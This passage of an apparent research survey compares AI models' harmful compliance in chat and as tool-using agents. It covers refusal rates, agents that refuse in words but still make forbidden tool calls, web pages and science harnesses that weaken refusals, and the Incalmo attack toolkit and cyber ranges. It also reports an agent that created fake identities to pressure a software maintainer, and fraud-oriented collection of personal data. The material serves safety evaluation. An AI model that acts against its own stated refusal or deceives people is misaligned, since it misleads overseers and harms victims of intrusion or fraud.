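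Newer models still complete some of the harmful tasks. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 16.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24.3% for GPT-5.1 and 45.9% for Gemini 3 Flash when each harmful task is given in a single prompt. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 77.8% and 76.0% on the harmless twins, so their lower scores on the harmful tasks were mostly due to refusal rather than lack of ability.

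AgentHarm's main results all come from agents with tools. They show how willing and able an agent is, but not what the tools changed.

### The same requests in chat and on a computer

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison. Its benchmark, CUAHarm, has two sets of 52 requests, one of common malicious prompts, such as a request to write fake news, and one of computer tasks, such as turning off a firewall or adding a hidden administrator account. After each computer task, a program checks the state of the machine, for example whether the firewall is off.

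The researchers put the common malicious prompts, word for word, to nine models as chatbots and again as agents with a command line. These are the shares on which each model succeeded:

| Model | As a chatbot | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 44% |
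| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 17% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 42% | 67% |

Success rose in eight of the nine, and the average roughly doubled, from about 13% to 28%. Nearly all of the increase came from models refusing less often. In 17 of the 18 cells, the success and refusal rates add up to 100%, so in those cells a model that didn't refuse always succeeded. This is unsurprising because many of the prompts require only text, and the agent's instructions were to answer such questions from memory and save the answer to a file.

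Each model had one attempt at each prompt, so the individual changes are uncertain. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 2 successes to 11, a rise with a 95% interval of about 5 to 30 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12-point fall runs from a 28-point fall to a 5-point rise, so the change could be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that the agent and chatbot conditions differed in more than the command line. The agent had instructions to try its best and not to give up easily. Tian and colleagues list the companies' own chat sites for the chatbot condition, and those sites may have had extra safeguards. The results are good evidence that these models refused less as agents, but not that the command line was the reason.

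On the 52 computer tasks, agents with a command line succeeded 65% of the time on average, while agents that used screenshots and a mouse succeeded 28% of the time. Refusal rates were almost the same, at 23% and 25%, so the gap in success here comes mostly from ability. For example, an agent trying to turn off the firewall with a mouse might open an unrelated program and get stuck in it. Claude 4 Sonnet completed none of the tasks with screenshots and a mouse, though it refused only 42% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well either way, at 90% and 88%.

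Tian and colleagues also wrote benign versions of the computer tasks and gave them to one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its refusal rate fell from 30.8% on the harmful tasks to zero on the benign versions, and its success rate rose from 59.6% to 82.7%. The model completed 86% of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, close to its success rate on the benign versions, so it does not seem to have refused mainly hard tasks or mainly easy ones.

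### Refusing in words but making the call

Compliance is harder to define for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can refuse in its written reply and still carry out the request through a tool. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often this happens. They gave six models mock tools in settings such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals, then asked the models, with and without jailbreaks, to fetch or export protected data.

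All six models sometimes refused in writing but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs (about 5%) even when the instructions stressed safety. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79%) in which it refused in writing, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model that makes a forbidden tool call and then refuses may still give a malicious user little. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, which comes after all the tool calls, and counted it as a refusal only if it revealed no personal data. The model may have looked up the records, recognised the problem and declined to pass them on. If the call made a payment or deleted something, however, the refusal comes too late. Most models more often made a forbidden call and also showed the user the data. With neutral instructions, this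 happened in between 11% and 57% of runs.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared how models handle requests in chat and with tools. Each request had three matched versions: plain chat, tools, and tools with extra pressure to comply. In chat, five downloadable models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests. With tools and no extra pressure, they made unsafe tool calls on between 10% (Command R7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they had refused in chat.

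That measure can only show safety getting worse, because it leaves out requests that a model accepted in chat and handled safely with tools. The totals differ in direction between models. Qwen3-14B failed to refuse 25% of harmful requests in chat and made unsafe calls on 54% with tools. For Command R7B the figures were 33% and 11%, and the figure was also lower with tools for Mistral-7B and Gemma 3 27B. The comparison is rough, since a chat reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, and an agent can do harm without calling a tool.

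A model can give many harmful replies without calling a tool. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven small downloadable models a tool that fetches a web page. One of them, a version of Mistral-7B, used the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it answered most of the others from memory, and 67.2% of its replies were harmful overall. Counting only tool calls would have made it look like the safest of the seven. Across all the models, about a third of the tool calls made for harmful requests came with a written refusal.

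### Retrieved web pages

The content a search tool returns can also affect whether a model complies. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this with 320 harmful requests and 1,405 real web pages. They rated each page on how closely it matched the request and on its stance, which ranged from opposing the act to helping with it. Eight downloadable models answered the requests with and without a page, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full help).

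| Condition | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Relevant page pasted into the request | 2.47 |
| Relevant page fetched by the model with a tool | 2.66 |
| Relevant page fetched first, harmful request made afterwards | 2.44 |
| Irrelevant page fetched by the model with a tool | 1.72 |

The share of harmful answers (those scoring at least 3) rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% when the model fetched a relevant page. Pasting the same text into the request produced more than three quarters of the rise in the average score, so most of the effect comes from the text. Fetching the page with a tool added a little more harm, but this extra harm disappeared when the model fetched the page in response to a harmless instruction and received the harmful request in the next message. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has begun to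 act on it.

Pages that warned against the act also raised the score, from 1.80 to 2.25, and helpful pages raised it to 2.91. In one case, a model wrote a threat it had otherwise refused to write after it was given a workplace safety page about responding to bomb threats. The harmful details in such answers were often missing from the page. When the researchers hid the words specific to the topic, the model refused again. They think that a page on the subject prompts the model to use what it already knows, whether the page helps with the act or warns against it. The score combines willingness to help with the quality of the help, so some of the rise from the more helpful pages may reflect greater ability.

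The effect of warning pages was much weaker in some models. It was statistically reliable in five of the eight and slightly negative in one. Among commercial models, warning pages raised the average by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which nearly always refused, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. A search tool may therefore have little effect on whether a model complies if it already refuses firmly.

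### Five science harnesses

The most recent comparison involves complete harnesses for scientific work. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first on their own and then inside each of five harnesses. The requests asked how to change a compound to make it more dangerous. Each system had three tries at each request, and the researchers counted a success if judges based on GPT-5.5 rated any of the three answers harmful. These are the changes in percentage points when the request was direct, with no jailbreak:

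| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

Ten of the 20 changes are zero or negative, including all of those for GPT-6-Luna, the newest model. A 2-point change amounts to one request. The large increases are mainly in the two older models, and the largest come from one harness, DrugAgent. DrugAgent raised the share of requests that GPT-5.2 answered harmfully from 2% to 72%. These figures allow three tries per request, which exaggerates the change. The average for a single try rose from 1.3% to 50.0%, a gain of 48.7 points instead of 70.

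Fewer refusals did not always lead to more harmful answers. With GPT-5.2, DrugAgent reduced refusals from 98.7% to 18.7%, which accounts for the jump in harmful answers. With GPT-6-Luna, it reduced refusals from 46.0% to 8.7%, but the rate of harmful answers per try also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%. That model mostly stopped refusing without giving answers that the judges considered harmful. A fall in refusals alone therefore does not show that a harness has made a model more useful to a criminal.

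A harness could improve a model's performance on science questions without weakening its refusals. On 50 difficult science questions, STELLA raised GPT-5.2's score from 62% to 76% and left its rate of harmful answers at 2%. DrugAgent lowered the score to 28%. No chemist checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so these results mainly measure willingness to give such answers, not whether science tools make them better. Under adaptive attacks, which reword a request in response to the model's replies, nearly every harness increased harmful answers, and disabling most of the tools in two of the harnesses had little effect.

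### Why refusals change

The simplest explanation is that agents receive different instructions. Developers usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message, and an agent's system prompt tends to include instructions to act and finish the job. Changing the instructions alone can have a large effect on refusals. Cartagena and Teixeira kept the tools the same and changed only a few sentences of the system prompt. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with a safety reminder, 31% with neutral instructions and 16% with encouragement to use tools. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the range was much narrower, from 95% to 74%. In AgentHarm, adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 82.6%.

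Encouraging a model to use tools doesn't always make it less safe. DeepSeek V3.2 avoided forbidden calls in 21% of runs with neutral instructions and in 50% when encouraged to use tools. This was mostly because it called fewer tools of any kind. Among runs in which it called at least one tool, the share with no forbidden calls rose only from 14% to 22%.

Several studies that found large drops in refusals changed the instructions along with the tools, including CUAHarm and the earlier test in which refusals fell in all eight downloadable models. Gupta and colleagues also worded their tool requests differently, and say they cannot attribute the gap to tools alone. In their tests, a safety reminder reduced the gap for every model but did not close it. Qwen3-14B still made unsafe calls on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

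Another possibility is that tool descriptions, results and earlier steps weaken the effect of the model's safety training by making the input longer. The web page experiment is the best test of this, because Nawal and colleagues replaced relevant pages with irrelevant ones but kept the tool and its instructions. The average harm score fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the 1.80 that the models scored with no page or tool. In this experiment, neither a longer input nor the use of a tool was enough to make the models more compliant without content about the harmful subject. Each request needed only one page, so the result doesn't rule out an effect in agents that run for hundreds of steps.

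The explanation researchers raise most often is that developers train refusals mostly on written answers, so the refusals don't carry over to tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless ones with normal answers, and included no tool calls. In three models, tool calls on harmful requests then fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. Training on written refusals can therefore carry over to tool calls, at least in these three models. The results for the other four were unclear because the training also damaged their ordinary tool use: two stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, one called it less often and one produced garbled calls. Each model was trained only once.

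To find the cause, Gupta and colleagues identified a pattern of activity inside the models that differs between harmful and harmless requests and is linked to refusing. This signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. Most of these calls were prevented because the model stopped using tools, not because it used them more safely. The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the effect.

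Changed instructions have the strongest support of the three explanations, and longer input has the weakest. The evidence on training is harder to interpret, because training on written refusals carries over to tool calls in some models, but nobody has compared it with training refusals directly on tool calls. Nawal and colleagues propose comparing equal amounts of training on written refusals, on tool calls, and on both.

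## Command lines and attack toolkits in computer break-ins

Refusals complicate the measurement of break-ins less than that of most other kinds of misuse, because evaluators mostly test models that will carry out the attack or have their safeguards switched off. The tests therefore mainly measure ability, and the results depend heavily on what the evaluator compares. Comparing a model that has a command line with one that has no tools reveals little, since a model that can only write text can't interact with another machine. It is more useful to test what a specialised toolkit adds to an ordinary command line, and whether stronger models still need the toolkit.

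### What a command line gives a model

A command line, or shell, is a program that takes a typed instruction, runs it and returns the output as text. In many of the tests described here, the shell runs on Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with standard security software for tasks such as scanning networks and exploiting known flaws. A model given a command line in these studies therefore usually also gets many of the tools that security professionals use.

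A shell also lets a model test an exploit and correct it when it fails. Such second tries matter a great deal when many steps all have to work. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each of which works with probability p, independently of the others. The attack then succeeds with probability p^10. If the model gets up to three tries at each step, the chance of completing a step rises to 1 − (1 − p)^3, with these results for the whole attack:

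| Chance that one try at a step works | Attack succeeds, one try per step | Attack succeeds, up to three tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 80% | 11% | 92% |
| 95% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 98% | 82% | almost 100% |

The last column is too optimistic for real attacks, because a model working from a wrong assumption about a server may fail three times in the same way, and it may not detect that a step has failed. But as the arithmetic shows, modest differences in reliability at each step can decide whether the whole attack works.

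Early experiments with tools for hacking agents used capture-the-flag challenges. EnIGMA, a harness from 2024, gave models interactive tools such as a debugger, which an agent could not operate through a shell that ran each command to completion before accepting another. EnIGMA included ablations to measure what the tools contributed. Cybench, which introduced the harder of the two puzzle sets in the joint testing exercise, also compared several harnesses. These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, since the strongest models solve most puzzles of this kind.

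### What an attack toolkit adds

Criminals often have to pass through several machines to reach a company's data. In the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, attackers used a publicly known flaw to enter two web servers. On one, they found plain-text passwords, which they used to reach the database servers and take data from 48 databases.

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, tested whether models could carry out attacks like this one. They first tried four existing ways of using a model for hacking, on ten simulated networks, and almost all the attempts failed. The best system was an ordinary shell with a prompt that the researchers had written with an expert at a leading AI company. Using Claude Sonnet 4, it took data from one database server in a copy of the Equifax network, and some of the data in one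 other network. The researchers then read the logs to find out what had gone wrong, and designed a toolkit, also called Incalmo, to address these problems.

| Problem with the ordinary shell | What the logs showed | What Incalmo does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant work | 47% to 90% of what the model tried, depending on the model and network, did not help the attack | The model chooses from five high-level tasks |
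| Faulty execution | The model used incorrect commands for 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks | Conventional programs turn each task into working commands |
| Weak control of captured machines | The model often reran an exploit each time it wanted to give a machine an instruction | A control server keeps a connection to each captured machine |
| Cluttered context | In one run, 108 commands filled the context with 54,000 tokens, including one output of over 30,000 characters | A database records what the attack has found, and the model looks up what it needs |

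The five tasks are scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information, and taking data out. The model writes short programs that call these tasks, so it can order the same action on many machines at once. Incalmo also has a service that uses what the attack has found so far to work out which routes through the network look possible.

In one run on the Equifax copy, Sonnet 4 first had Incalmo infect a web server that turned out to be a dead end. It then moved to the other web server, asked for a search, and got back the passwords for the databases. Sonnet 4 chose each step, and Incalmo carried it out and recorded the machines and passwords gained. The model did not have to write an exploit or work out how to route the stolen data through the network.

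### Incalmo against an ordinary shell

For the main comparison, Singer and colleagues had Sonnet 4 attack 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each. With each system, the model had five attempts per network and up to 75 minutes per attempt. The researchers designed ten of the networks by hand, partly from reports of real attacks, and generated the other 30 with an algorithm. The goal was to steal important files in ten networks and to take full control of important machines in the rest.

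| Result with Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary shell | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at least one target in at least one of five attempts | 3 of 40 networks | 37 of 40 |
| Reached at least one target in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| Reached at least half of the targets across the five attempts | 0 | 21 |
| Reached every target across the five attempts | 0 | 9 |

The toolkit added 85 percentage points on the measure in the first row. Incalmo succeeded on 34 networks where the shell failed, and the shell never succeeded where Incalmo failed. The formula for paired results gives a standard error of √(34 − 34² ÷ 40) ÷ 40, or about 5.6 points, and a 95% interval of roughly 74 to 96 points. That interval covers only chance variation among networks of this type, and real company networks could give a very different result.

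The first row is a generous measure, since one target in one attempt is enough to count as a success. The second row puts limits on the effect per attempt. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts at 28 networks and in one to four attempts at nine others, for a total of 149 to 176 successes in 200 attempts. The shell succeeded in 3 to 12. The toolkit therefore added between 68.5 and 86.5 percentage points per attempt, so the large effect is not due to the generous measure.

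The 85 points measure the benefit of a specialised toolkit over a general one, not the benefit of having tools at all, because the model in the weaker condition already had a command line and standard security software. That condition was a fairly strong baseline for Incalmo, since Singer and colleagues chose the best combination of system and model from their first round of tests. However, some strong models were missing, because a safeguard in OpenAI's service stopped the company's reasoning models from carrying out attacks.

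Automation without a language model also did badly. The researchers tried Caldera, a free attack-simulation program with more than 1,000 actions and several automatic strategies for choosing among them. It made little progress on the ten networks and often attacked the machine it was running on. This suggests that the model's planning contributed a good deal to Incalmo's success. But Caldera and Incalmo are different programs, so a cleaner test would keep Incalmo's five tasks and replace the model with a simple fixed rule.

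Successful attacks with Incalmo took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. Singer and colleagues published the code so that defenders could test their own networks, but anyone else can get it too.

### Which parts of the toolkit matter

To find out which parts of Incalmo were responsible, Singer and colleagues removed some of them and reran the attacks on ten of the networks, using ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

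| Version | What the model could use | Networks where it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Full toolkit | Five high-level tasks and the information services | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Without the information services | Five high-level tasks | 1 to 5 fewer than the full toolkit |
| Without the high-level tasks | 19 low-level actions and the information services | 0 of 10 with every model |

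The result in the last row is zero even though the 19 low-level actions match the ones Incalmo uses to carry out the five tasks, and include a ready-made exploit for the flaw used against Equifax. These models therefore had working actions available but could not combine them into an attack.

That version limited the model to the 19 actions, whereas a model with an ordinary shell can type any command. The shell did slightly better, with some success on two of the ten networks. The ablation therefore supports only the conclusion that a few large actions work far better than many small ones when a model must choose from a fixed menu. It doesn't show how a model would do with both the 19 actions and a free shell.

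The effect of the information services is probably larger than the ablation suggests. When the researchers cut the model off from the services, the programs that carry out the five tasks kept using them. Captured machines stayed on record, for example, even though the model could no longer look them up. The gap of 1 to 5 networks therefore measures only the benefit of letting the model consult the services itself.

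Another experiment replaced the conventional programs inside the toolkit with language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the planning, and other copies of it carried out the tasks by writing their own commands, with at most ten exchanges per task. When models did all five jobs, the system failed on all three networks tested. When a model took over only the job of moving between machines, the system still succeeded on all three. This roughly fits the ten-step arithmetic above, because an attack is much more likely to succeed with one unreliable part than with five. The ten-exchange limit was meant to control costs, and a higher limit might have helped.

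Small models with the toolkit also beat large models without it. Between them, the smaller models succeeded on nine of the ten networks with Incalmo, while the larger ones succeeded on two with a shell. On the Equifax copy, Claude Haiku 3.5 with the toolkit took the data from every database, while the much stronger Sonnet 4 with a shell took a single file. Singer and colleagues conclude that the level at which a model gives instructions matters more than its size. Their results support this conclusion for these networks and are consistent with the finding that, on harmless tasks, expert-written skills can help a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

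Even with the full toolkit, the number of networks successfully attacked ranged from six to nine depending on the model. In one attempt, Haiku 3.5 wasted 35 minutes infecting the same 15 web servers twice. Singer and colleagues saw meaningful results only with models hosted by companies. The downloadable models they tried, including versions of DeepSeek and Llama 3, did not follow instructions well enough to use a shell correctly. In 2025, someone using a model this way would therefore probably have needed an account with an AI company, which could have noticed the misuse.

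### How far the Incalmo result carries

Anthropic described an earlier round of the research, which tested six models on ten networks and had much the same results. With the toolkit, models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four, while without it one model took one file. The company also listed three limits: the attacks relied on known flaws, the networks had no active defences, and the researchers built some of the toolkit with these scenarios in mind. Attackers would have to add new tools to threaten real networks.

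The measured effect is probably too large because the toolkit suits the simulated networks. To move between machines, Incalmo finds a flaw and looks for a matching exploit in its own library or in Metasploit, a widely used collection. The simulated networks had flaws with matching exploits. On a network without such flaws, the search would return nothing, and the toolkit would lose much of its advantage over a shell.

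The lack of defenders makes break-ins easier with either system, so both success rates are too high, but adding defenders could widen or narrow the difference between them. Incalmo controls captured machines with openly available malware from the Caldera project, which security software may already recognise. A model improvising with a shell would leave less familiar traces, but it would also make many more mistakes, and each failed command could set off an alarm. Only a test with defences in place could show which effect is larger.

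Some weaknesses in planning remained even with the toolkit. In the three networks where Incalmo failed, the attack required one scan from outside the network and another from inside. The models did not seem to account for the same scan giving different results from different places. In other networks, the model took one target and stopped, although the toolkit could have shown it routes to more.

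### When a newer model needs the toolkit less

In January 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up, *AI Models on Realistic Cyber Ranges*. It compares three attempts on the Equifax copy, two by Claude Sonnet 3.5 and one by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Stage of the attack | Sonnet 3.5 with a shell | Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo | Sonnet 4.5 with a shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the targets | Searched its own machine, then gave up | Done by the toolkit in seconds | Done by the model in about two minutes |
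| Identifying the flaw | Not reached | Supplied by the toolkit | Recalled by the model from its training |
| Exploiting it | Not reached | Done by the toolkit | Exploit written by the model |
| Taking the data | Not reached | 48 database files | At least 2 database files |

With only a shell, Sonnet 3.5 judged its environment too restricted and stopped without ever scanning the target network. With the toolkit, the same model planned an attack that reached all 48 databases. Anthropic infers that Sonnet 3.5 could already reason about strategy but lacked the technical knowledge and persistence to act on it. Sonnet 4.5 had both, and it recognised the web server's software, recalled a flaw in it and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up.

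On this network, much of Incalmo's benefit therefore came from making up for abilities that the later model had but the models available to Singer and colleagues lacked. The ten-step example shows how quickly such a benefit can shrink as models improve. A toolkit that makes each step work 98% of the time raises the chance of completing all ten steps from 11% to 82% for a model whose own steps work 80% of the time, a gain of 71 points. For a model whose own steps work 95% of the time, the gain is only 22 points.

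However, Sonnet 4.5 could not do without the toolkit in general. On five of the nine networks in the follow-up, it could not make meaningful progress without it. On the Equifax copy, it succeeded with a shell in only two of five attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The amount of data it took is also uncertain. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, relays the claim that the model can take all of the simulated personal data, but the example run that Anthropic published lists "2+ database files".

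The Equifax flaw may also have been unusually easy for a model to recall, because it is one of the best-documented flaws of the past decade and will have appeared many times in the training data. A toolkit's library covers obscure flaws as well as famous ones, which could partly explain why the shell was enough on this network but not on others.

Anthropic's comparison leaves out one of the four combinations, Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo, so readers can't calculate the toolkit's effect on the newer model. The five networks where a shell was not enough suggest that the effect was still substantial in January, but they don't show how large it was.

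### Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones"

Later models got much further in tests that did not focus on an attack toolkit. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones". According to AISI, the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so its average might have been higher with more tokens.

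AISI judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access to them, but that the test could not establish whether it could break into a well-defended network. The model also failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

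In AISI tests in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No earlier model had completed "Cooling Tower", according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

### Zero Energy

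AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has three separately administered groups of Windows machines, one each for corporate, management and research use. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines. The goal was to take administrative control of the research group by recovering a scrambled record of its main administrator's password.

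In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI aimed to test whether models could discover and exploit a route that nobody had planted. It told the models only the objective.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

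The count for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra would also have had 12 runs, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Succeeding in all 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be chance.

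A misconfigured router made the range easier than AISI intended. The models were meant to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and then work inwards, but the error let a model disguise its connections as internal traffic and reach protected internal systems directly from its starting machine. The successes therefore don't show that the Astra models could have completed the attack from the intended starting position. The comparison between models is less affected, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

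Other features also made the task easier than an attack on a real company with similar protections. Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The network was small and had no real users. It also had none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on, which makes it unusual but not necessarily easier to attack. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study by the research organisation RAND, also argues that tests need active defenders. It warns that capture-the-flag challenges and networks of passive machines may soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between models.

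AISI notes that other omissions may have lowered the results, which a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved.

### Why Zero Energy doesn't measure a tool effect

As far as Zorz's account shows, all three models began on a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no passwords for the Windows systems, and none had a ready-made attack toolkit like Incalmo. Zorz does not report whether they also had the same harness and budget.

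If both models used the same harness and tools, the 100-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's score and GPT-5.6 Sol's is the effect of changing the model, and it doesn't show how much the tools helped. The published results would be the same whether a toolkit had raised GPT-5.6 Sol from no successes to twelve or had made no difference. If the harnesses differed, the 100 points also include the effect of the harness.

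How much a newer model improves results also depends on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's own tasks. In simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. The gap was 100 points on AISI's Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. On Irregular's tasks that involve avoiding detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. This near-tie is a reason for caution about the Zero Energy result, because nobody was looking for the intruder in that test. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

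Measuring a toolkit's effect on Zero Energy would take at least two more sets of runs, one with GPT-5.6 Sol using the toolkit and one with an Astra model using it. The GPT-5.6 Sol runs would test whether the toolkit produced any successes. The Astra models already succeeded in every run, so the toolkit could help them only by making the attack faster or cheaper, for example by bringing GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost well below $168.

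Even then, the comparison would differ from the one Singer and colleagues made. AISI reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges. In 2025, removing Incalmo deprived a model of everything the toolkit did. A model that can write the missing parts during the attack loses only the time and tokens needed to write them. Similarly, the models in the joint exercise lost little besides tokens when evaluators removed the Python tool but left Python on the machine.

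This flexibility also makes mistakes in the test environment more serious. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes another AISI cyber test, in which an agent created fake online identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

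## Web search, messaging and voice tools in fraud

A fraudster needs a person to believe something and act on it, unlike a network intruder, who needs machines to run the right commands. Most frauds pass through five stages, and a tool that helps with one stage may not help with the next.

| Stage | Tools that affect it | What a model can't do without them |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Web search, page navigation | List people it doesn't remember from training |
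| Gathering details | Web search, databases of profiles | Learn a stranger's current job, projects or contacts |
| Making contact | Email, messaging accounts, phone lines | Deliver a message or place a call |
| Sustaining the conversation | Messaging accounts, stored notes, timers | Write first, or remember what the victim said last week |
| Taking the money | Browser control, payment services | Log in to an account or transfer anything |

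A user can do much of this by hand, so the tools may save little more than an hour's work on a single victim, but that work makes up most of the cost of a fraud that targets thousands.

### Why fraud is harder to score than a break-in

A program can check whether a break-in worked, but whether a fraud works depends on a person's decision, which varies with the person, the day and the story. Researchers also can't steal from participants, and even for a harmless deception they usually need an ethics board's approval and must explain the deception to participants afterwards.

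Studies of these tools in fraud measure outcomes short of an actual loss, such as clicks on a link, installations of a harmless app, or what people say they would do. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measures suspicion rather than clicks. Its researchers had ethical concerns about testing emails on the people they were written for, so they asked other participants how suspicious the emails looked.

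A click is only one step towards a loss:

expected loss per email = chance of a click × chance that the person then hands over details × chance that money leaves the account × average amount taken

A tool that doubles the chance of a click doubles the expected loss only if the other three terms stay the same. Those terms may change, because the extra people who click may be warier than those who would have clicked without the tool.

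### Collecting personal details with and without the web

In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few fraud experiments with a no-tool condition. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash tasks in up to three conditions: no tools, a search tool that returned short extracts from Google, and search plus functions for opening pages and following links.

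One task was to collect the names, email addresses, phone numbers, offices and web pages of computer science professors, given only the names of ten leading universities. With search and navigation, GPT-4o correctly named 570 professors and Claude 612, and each found email addresses for about 95% of them. Across the five types of detail, GPT-4o averaged 497 correct items and Claude 536, while neither averaged more than 350 without the web. Gemini refused the task in every condition.

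Web access helped most with obscure people. When GPT-4o could navigate the web, it found 99% of the students in 50 professors' research groups, and 99% of the names it gave were correct. Without web access, it mostly invented names, and search extracts alone helped little.

In one case, Claude found more real professors without tools (795) than with navigation (612). But 43% of the 1,384 professors it listed without tools were wrong. These errors might not matter to a fraudster sending bulk email, since a message to someone who doesn't exist costs almost nothing.

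Kim and colleagues counted a phone number or other contact detail as found if any of five queries returned it, so a single query would succeed less often. All of the information was already public, so for a fraudster much of the benefit is saved time and money. With search, collecting one person's details took about nine seconds and cost 2.2 cents.

The same researchers had the models write social media posts in the names of 50 professors. Three models then judged whether the professor had really written each post. For a post recommending AI research, the share they accepted as genuine rose from 75.5% without the web to 93.9% with web navigation for GPT-4o, and from 22% to 74% for Gemini. However, the judges could look up personal facts about the professor, so the score favors posts containing the kind of facts a search tool supplies. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the judges, but they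 worked from the same instructions. A reader who checks nothing might find the vaguer posts written without the web just as convincing.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

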